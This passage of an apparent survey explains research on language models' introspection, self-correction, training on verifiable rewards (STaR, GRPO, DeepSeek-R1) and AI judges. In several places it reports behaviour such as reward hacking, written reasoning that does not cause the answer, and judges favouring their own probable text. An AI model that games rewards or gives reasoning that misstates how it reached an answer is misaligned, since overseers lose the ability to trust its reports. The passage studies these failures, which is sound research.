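Later replies have also been mostly negative about other kinds of self-knowledge. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences, and the results cast doubt on claims of introspection. In another test, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models wrote a sentence and then reported their own sampling temperature. Models that had written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and an outside model that read the sentence judged the temperature just as well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder and colleagues' comparison with two 8-billion-parameter models that predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. The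 model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

### Planted thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a Claude model could detect a change made directly to its activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Lindsey recorded the activations while the model read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average over other words to get a pattern representing dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes before the injected word had appeared in its output and also named the concept.

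Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward answering yes. Base models showed no net ability to detect injections, so the ability seems to come from later training.

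Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two large open models could often tell that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify it, and that their most common wrong guess was "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that models could detect an injection but couldn't reliably distinguish it from an oddity in the prompt. The objection to calling this introspection is that it is ordinary anomaly detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly inside oneself is still introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal state and doesn't merely translate it into words. The study also traces the ability to a small circuit that recurs in three model families.

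Which side is right about the word matters little for self-correction. An injected pattern comes from outside the model's processing, whereas an ordinary mistake is produced by that processing and was often the most probable continuation, so the model may have no anomaly to detect.

### The generation-verification gap

To benefit from checking its own work, a model must be better at judging answers than at producing them, but it doesn't need privileged access. The generation-verification gap measures this as the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

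Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers and accepts 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 60%, compared with 40% overall, so the gap is 20 points. If the model had accepted 20 right and 30 wrong answers, the gap would have been zero. The relative gap divides the gap by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives one third. This helps compare weak and strong models, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

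Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap in several families of base models. For each question they drew 128 answers and had the same model check each one once. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, as long as the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, but the absolute gap did not. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every kind of check.

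The team also had models check each other's answers. A stronger checker increased the gap, while a stronger answerer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. These effects oppose each other when a model checks itself, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a larger gap.

On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of them correctly, and selection added less than one percentage point. This makes sense, since checking who won a battle takes the same knowledge as naming the winner.

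The results on Sudoku are more surprising. Checking a completed grid is mechanical, yet on four-by-four puzzles the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter model was right in 9% of its attempts, and using its own checks to select among its answers added 17 points. The common claim that verification is easier than generation may therefore hold for a problem but not for a particular model attempting it.

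### Correcting an answer

In 2023 two methods made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, a model writes feedback on its own answer and then revises the answer. In Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and tries again with those notes in its prompt. Published results looked good.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined where the gains came from. In Reflexion and a related method, the experimenters had used the reference answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended if the first answer was right, so the model had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

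Huang and colleagues ran the loop both ways, with up to two rounds of correction:

| Model and test | First answer | Reference answers decide when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

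Nearly all of the rise from 75.8% to 89.7% could have come from guessing again after being told an answer was wrong, rather than from skill at correcting errors. The common-sense questions offer five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random option not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

Without the reference answers, the models often changed right answers to wrong ones. Asking a model to review its answer can imply that the answer is wrong, so Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings, but none produced a gain. Some of the drops in accuracy are small enough to be noise, since most models were tested on only 200 questions per test, but an effective method should have produced some gains.

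Huang and colleagues also objected that, in a constrained writing task, Self-Refine's feedback instructions stated requirements that the first prompt had left unclear. When they put these requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They did not object to correction that uses outside feedback, such as the result of running code.

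### Training models to correct themselves

Prompting a model to correct itself may fail because its training never rewarded good corrections. Kumar and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over two attempts at the same problem and gives extra reward when the second attempt turns a wrong answer into a right one. Computing that reward requires known answers, so the model learns to correct itself under supervision, although it can do so without those answers after training.

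In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models lack the knowledge to correct errors or just don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in this rate when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers in 60% of cases when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

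The training data for these models rarely contained corrections. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, at least three quarters of the examples had no word like "wait" or "however" to signal a correction. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections cut the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any fine-tuning, cut it by 89.3% on average.

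That last figure should be read with caution because every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so a cue to reconsider could only help. In Huang and colleagues' tests, most first answers were right, and cues to reconsider made results worse. The planted errors also exaggerate how much unused ability models have to correct errors. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the error was in the user's message.

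### Reflection in reasoning models

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length write "wait" without being prompted, and in Tsui's test they had little or no blind spot. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-correction explains these models' success, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. They marked every point in the reasoning where the model had reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next.

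More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions with either one or six candidate answers, keeping the amount of text equal. The models were 4.05 points more accurate when trained on the six-answer solutions, which contained more reflection. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

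These results are compatible with Tsui's. Kang and colleagues examined only what the model did after giving a complete candidate answer, so they treated an error it fixed mid-calculation as part of the first attempt. Reasoning models may be good at catching errors as they work but poor at overturning a conclusion they have reached. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) offers similar evidence. After checking its finished answers, DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed ones, all by changing the formatting. Prompts that asked for the cause of the failure and a different strategy worked better, but the researchers had cut the reasoning off at a wrong answer, so they already knew the answer needed fixing.

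### From single errors to patterns

A model would have to notice what its failures have in common to direct its own training. Barkan and colleagues came closest to testing this. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, and they kept the results of earlier contracts in the prompt.

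Every model continued to predict success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, however, so it had become more cautious overall without getting better at telling which tasks it would fail. A model that learns only that it fails more often than it predicts still does not know what to practise.

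Asking a model directly about its tendencies doesn't work much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they do in tests of behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of much smaller models, and the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. A model asked for its weaknesses seems to list the weaknesses of language models in general. Logs of an agent's own failures are more useful to it because they record what that particular system did.

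Correctly diagnosing an error does not change a model's weights. The criticism and the new version are only text in its context, as when a model corrects a multiplication in a draft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's caution, too, could last only while the earlier contracts stayed in the prompt.

Fine-tuning a model on its revised answers would make both correct and incorrect revisions last, so a person or an automated check still has to tell them apart.

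## Learning from answers that can be checked

For some questions, a program can separate right answers from wrong ones with little computation. It can compare the result of a calculation with a known result, or run code on test inputs. Training can then repeat a loop in which the model writes many answers, the program marks them, and an optimiser makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Someone still has to supply a way to check the answers.

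### STaR and its hints

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran an early version of this loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They wanted the model to write out its reasoning before answering. They had thousands of questions with reference answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
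2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the reference answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the right answer in the prompt as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the reasoning they have kept, and use the new model in the next round.

Suppose the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. If a hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct option, the model only has to explain why that answer fits. The training example leaves out the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Without hints, a failed question adds nothing to the training set, so the model stops improving once it no longer solves new questions.

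On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning it to give answers without reasoning raised that to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as fine-tuned GPT-3, a model thirty times larger. On school mathematics, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints made little difference.

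The program checked only the final answer, and a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning got into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more solutions by sampling at a higher temperature, but the resulting models were worse because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. The loop also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic.

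### Rejection sampling and ReST-EM

In rejection sampling, a simpler approach, the model writes many answers to each question, a program throws out the wrong ones, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated this over several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems. The team kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They left out STaR's hints because, in early trials, these produced many solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

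The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. With a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each round aims at

p_new(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_old(y|x)

The training target removes the wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the right ones. If the model could fit this target exactly, then after one round it would solve every training problem it had solved even once. Improving on new problems is harder. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round, but accuracy on new problems did not. In mathematics, the larger model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. In coding, the second round made the model worse on new problems, probably because it had overfitted the small training set.

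ReST-EM reduced the need for human-written solutions. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 problems, and another copy on one of the model's own solutions to each. Training on the model's own solutions worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write. People still supplied the problems and the reference answers.

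### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

ReST-EM trains only on successful answers. Reinforcement learning also makes failed answers less probable, and it samples new answers from the updated model throughout training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective used in RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), open training recipes such as Tülu 3 established RLVR as a distinct approach.

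RLVR can fail by accepting answers that are not really correct, and Zhou and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers also does damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore too generous in describing the first as the only failure mode.

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the language model, to predict the reward. It then strengthens answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without this network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the group's average:

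A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is the answer's advantage, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
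|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. This makes useless detours in right answers more likely and correct steps in wrong answers less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move the probabilities and, like RLHF, subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model.

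If all 8 answers are wrong or all 8 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts, which raises the chance to 47%.

Many later variants deal with such weaknesses. *G3PO* (2026) describes several, including DAPO, whose dynamic sampling skips questions where every answer in the group got the same mark and draws others. The training program thus tracks which questions the model can answer correctly only some of the time, which is a crude way of finding a pattern in the model's performance. But the program is separate from the model, and it works question by question, without identifying what the failures have in common.

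GRPO's main advantage is that training takes less memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports that dropping the extra network roughly halves both. PPO did almost as well as GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics once the team had tuned it carefully, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied GRPO at large scale to DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to using the markers. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3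 million answers over 10,400 steps.

The team tracked the progress of its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

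Its reasoning also grew much longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It began to check its steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly. They presumably spread because responses that contained them were right more often. Kang and colleagues found that reflection rarely changes a finished answer, which suggests that most of the benefit came from work done before the model's first answer.

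Guo and colleagues' own training details make it hard to fully accept their claim that the longer reasoning came only from "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Using GRPO may have helped too. According to the preprint, PPO's usual way of applying its KL penalty can discourage long answers, and GRPO avoids this. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

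Whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes better use of old ones [is still disputed](#).

### What DeepSeek added by hand

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, with more human help. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. They also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. They later did another round of fine-tuning that included writing tasks, then more reinforcement learning with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

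| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on the rewritten examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

This work made the model far better at following instructions and giving answers that people like, but it barely improved the model's AIME score, and the model did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science test. The model's strength on problems with checkable answers therefore did not come from human demonstrations of reasoning.

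### Reasoning models in 2026

The same loop is still in use. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* describes how GRPO also taught a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search tool, without a larger model to imitate during training.

Tasks with many steps are harder because an agent may take dozens of actions before it gets any reward. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), training on them tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. One response is to build new tasks from an agent's observed failures. Checking is also more complicated. If a program grades a web search against a stored copy of the page, it rewards outdated facts. If it relies on an inaccurate log of what the agent did, it can reward actions that never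 happened.

### What people still provide

R1's reasoning training used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and a program compared the model's answer with the reference answer.

Tests for code can depend on a good deal of human work even when a model writes them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that do not publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team then used people's correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and their incorrect ones to select the tests that exposed real mistakes.

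People also have to choose a domain in which a program can mark the answers, even though [models can write some of their own problems](#). DeepSeek picked questions whose answer was a number, an expression, a multiple-choice option or a working program. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

### Right answers without the reasoning to support them

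RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the model's written reasoning may not be what produced that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k and record p_k, the probability that the model now gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

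CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from zero for identical distributions to about 0.69 when calculated with natural logarithms. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 however early the reasoning stops, the CIR is zero, which means its answer was set before it started to reason. If the probability is 0.2 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second, the CIR is about 0.14.

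Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. They also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended up low, these models did about as well as those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were about 18 points more accurate.

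So the reasoning became empty mainly on tasks where the model did not need it. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved. These results do not justify dismissing R1-Zero's long solutions to competition problems as irrelevant to its answers. But a rise in accuracy alone does not show that a model's written reasoning explains its answers.

Two methods improved the reasoning. The researchers tested the first on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, fine-tuning the model on 64 examples of reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. SR after reinforcement learning was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. The second method added CIR or SR to the reward, which didn't lower accuracy or require any examples.

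Some correct answers may be more useful for training than others. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) fine-tuned a small model on its own correct solutions, giving more weight to those in which its uncertainty varied overall but changed smoothly. Average accuracy was 1.93 points higher than with equal weights (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.44). Yet a model acting as judge had rated solutions picked by this measure slightly worse than correct solutions picked at random, which suggests that the solutions a judge rates higher are not necessarily better for training.

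### Proof checkers and open-ended writing

A formal proof checker examines the reasoning itself. It takes a theorem and proof written in a precise language such as Lean or Isabelle, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a lucky guess at the conclusion fails. It needs no reference answer and can therefore accept a valid proof that nobody has thought of. Zelikman and colleagues note that researchers were already training models on Lean proofs when STaR appeared, but this required problems translated into Lean and a model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

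Similar tools can prove that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Ordinary tests try only some inputs, so a sorting program could pass twenty of them and still fail on an unusual list. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses such a tool to provide the reward for training a model.

The checker cannot detect whether the specification matches what people wanted. If the specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. Someone has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. Hard theorems also bring back the problem of groups in which every answer fails, because a nearly complete proof receives the same zero as nonsense unless the developers find a way to reward partial progress.

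Open-ended writing has no equivalent check. Comparing an answer with a reference works when all correct answers agree, but two good essays on the same subject may not share a single sentence. A program can check some features of an essay, such as its length or whether a quotation appears in the source, but training on those checks would improve only those features. Readers decide whether the argument is convincing or the prose is worth reading.

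For R1, DeepSeek used human annotation for tasks of this kind and kept the reinforcement learning short. It used reward models for general questions only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at tasks that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but they say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning is still an open problem for tasks such as writing.

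## Letting a model judge instead of people

Ordinary code can't determine which of two essays is better argued, so OpenAI paid people to compare answers when it trained InstructGPT. Since 2022, developers have used language models for more and more of these comparisons. A model works faster and costs less than a contractor, and it may one day have to judge answers too difficult for people to assess. But a model's judgments can be wrong in ways that nobody notices during training.

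### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests, without people having to label harmful answers. They wrote short principles in plain language, 16 for each of the method's two stages, and called them a constitution.

The first stage uses critique and revision. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. A program then prompts the model to identify the harm in its answer, and the model writes that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy. The program next prompts it to rewrite the answer without the harm. These steps are repeated with principles drawn at random, and the developers fine-tune a model on the revised answers. Small models revised better when they wrote a critique first, but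 for large models the critique made little difference.

The second stage replaces the human comparisons about harm. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge model reads both along with one principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, those numbers become the label. A reward model learns from the labels, and reinforcement learning then works as in RLHF. The judge supplied more than 180,000 comparisons about harm, but people still supplied about 135,000 about helpfulness.

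The judge learned what harm is from human text during pretraining, and the principles only specify which question it should answer. This explains why Bai and colleagues saw little change in harmlessness when they varied the number of principles. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained a largely harmless assistant with one principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. More detailed principles gave them finer control over particular kinds of harm.

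Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI labels with human ones in *RLAIF*, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the model it started from 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. The AI judge's choices depended partly on the order of the answers, so the team showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The judge was also larger than the model being trained, so the method was partly a way of copying a stronger model. With a judge of the same size, raters still preferred the trained model to its starting point 68% of the time.

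Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, object that both methods assume the feedback is good without explaining why a model should learn anything from a judge no better than itself. They argue that it can learn because evaluating text is easier for models than writing it. They had three models write sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then say whether each sentence had used them all correctly.

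The smallest model wrote an acceptable sentence 27% of the time, and 42% of its verdicts were right. This comparison can't show that judging is easier than writing, because a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time. The middle model also did worse than a constant answer, and the largest beat one by only about 6 points. Training results provide better evidence for using a model as a judge. When Pang and colleagues used a model's evaluations of its own answers as the reward, its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.23% to 37.09%.

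### Self-rewarding models

In RLAIF, the judge stays fixed while the other model learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta used one model for both roles, so that its judging would improve as it learned. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and about 1,600 grading examples. In each later round, a separate, fixed chat version of Llama 2 wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became a pair for DPO.

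| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model's grading improved even though the later rounds contained no new examples of grading. This is a modest form of recursion, since the grader that produces the training signal got better too. However, the last column shows that answers more than doubled in length, and the test used another language model as its judge, of a kind known to favour long answers. The extra length therefore probably explains some of the gain in wins.

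In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both the length of the answers and the slow improvement in judging. When several answers scored almost equally well, they picked a shorter one as the winner. They also had the model compare pairs of its own judgments, a third role, and trained it to produce the better one. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the third role, it reached only 35.5% and gained less than a point in the fourth round. Training the judge delayed the plateau, but four rounds are too few to tell for how long.

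### A preference for the familiar

Language models used as judges also show self-preference bias, rating their own text above equally good text from others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models favoured their own text more strongly the better they were at recognising it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested a simpler cause. Their judges gave higher marks than people did to text to which they assigned a high probability, whoever had written it.

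In a self-rewarding loop, a judge's preference for probable text can affect the result. The judge picks the answer the model was already most likely to give, training makes that answer more likely, and the next judge assigns it an even higher probability. A preference for its own work over that of others can't affect the result, because the same model writes every candidate.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which this preference is the whole reward:

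r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this into the exact solution for RLHF, with the current model as the reference, gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one ideal round, 0.84 after two, and 0.96 after three, so the model ends up giving the same wrong answer almost every time.

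The paper's main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure of its favourite answer after T rounds with n pairs each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which its top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The number κ₀ measures how unsure the model was at the start, as the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the top answer. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the model class contains the ideal solution (realizability).

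Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can make up for a poor starting model, because the second term in the brackets, which depends on that model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their own definitions weaken this conclusion. Since c is the lowest confidence on any prompt, including at the start, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the other one, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For example, with n = 10,000, c = 0.1 and κ₀ = 5, the bracket falls from 5.4 after one round to 3.2 after three, then barely changes.

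The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads an answer and grades it, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. Fu and colleagues defend the simplification by citing work in which rewards of this kind beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But they prove only that the model becomes highly confident in its own top answer. Whether that answer is correct depends on the probabilities the model assigned to answers before the loop started.

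### Internal Coherence Maximization

A judge that marks answers one at a time can make a different mistake on each. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label a whole set of examples so that the labels would support one another. They called the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Each example might be a solution to a mathematics problem, for instance, with "true" and "false" as the possible labels. The method gives a complete set of labels D the score

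U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute it, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the log probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can apply. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α, which Wen and colleagues first set to 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

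If predictability were the only goal, a model could label everything "true", which would be useless. After a hundred examples marked "true", any model will predict "true" for the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore added simple rules. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and if answer A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

Subtracting a penalty for broken rules doesn't always prevent useless labellings. Suppose two questions have two different answers each, and under a sensible labelling the model predicts each of the four labels with a probability of 0.9. Then P is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42, and with no contradictions U is −21. If every label is "true" instead, the model might predict each with a probability of 0.99, so P is −0.04. Both questions now have two answers labelled true, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so I is 4 and U is −6,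 which is higher than the sensible labelling's score. Wen and colleagues saw many contradictions when they only maximised U, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

No computer could try every set of labels for thousands of examples. The search starts with eight random labels and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an example, usually one that a rule ties to examples with labels.
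2. It gives this example the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the label contradicts another, it tries every allowed combination for the pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape early mistakes. At the starting temperature of 10, the search accepts 61% of changes that lower U by 5, and after 1,000 steps it accepts 2% of them. It can also return to an example and change its label. Starting with eight entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, but starting with random labels for every example often left the search stuck. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

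### Results without human labels

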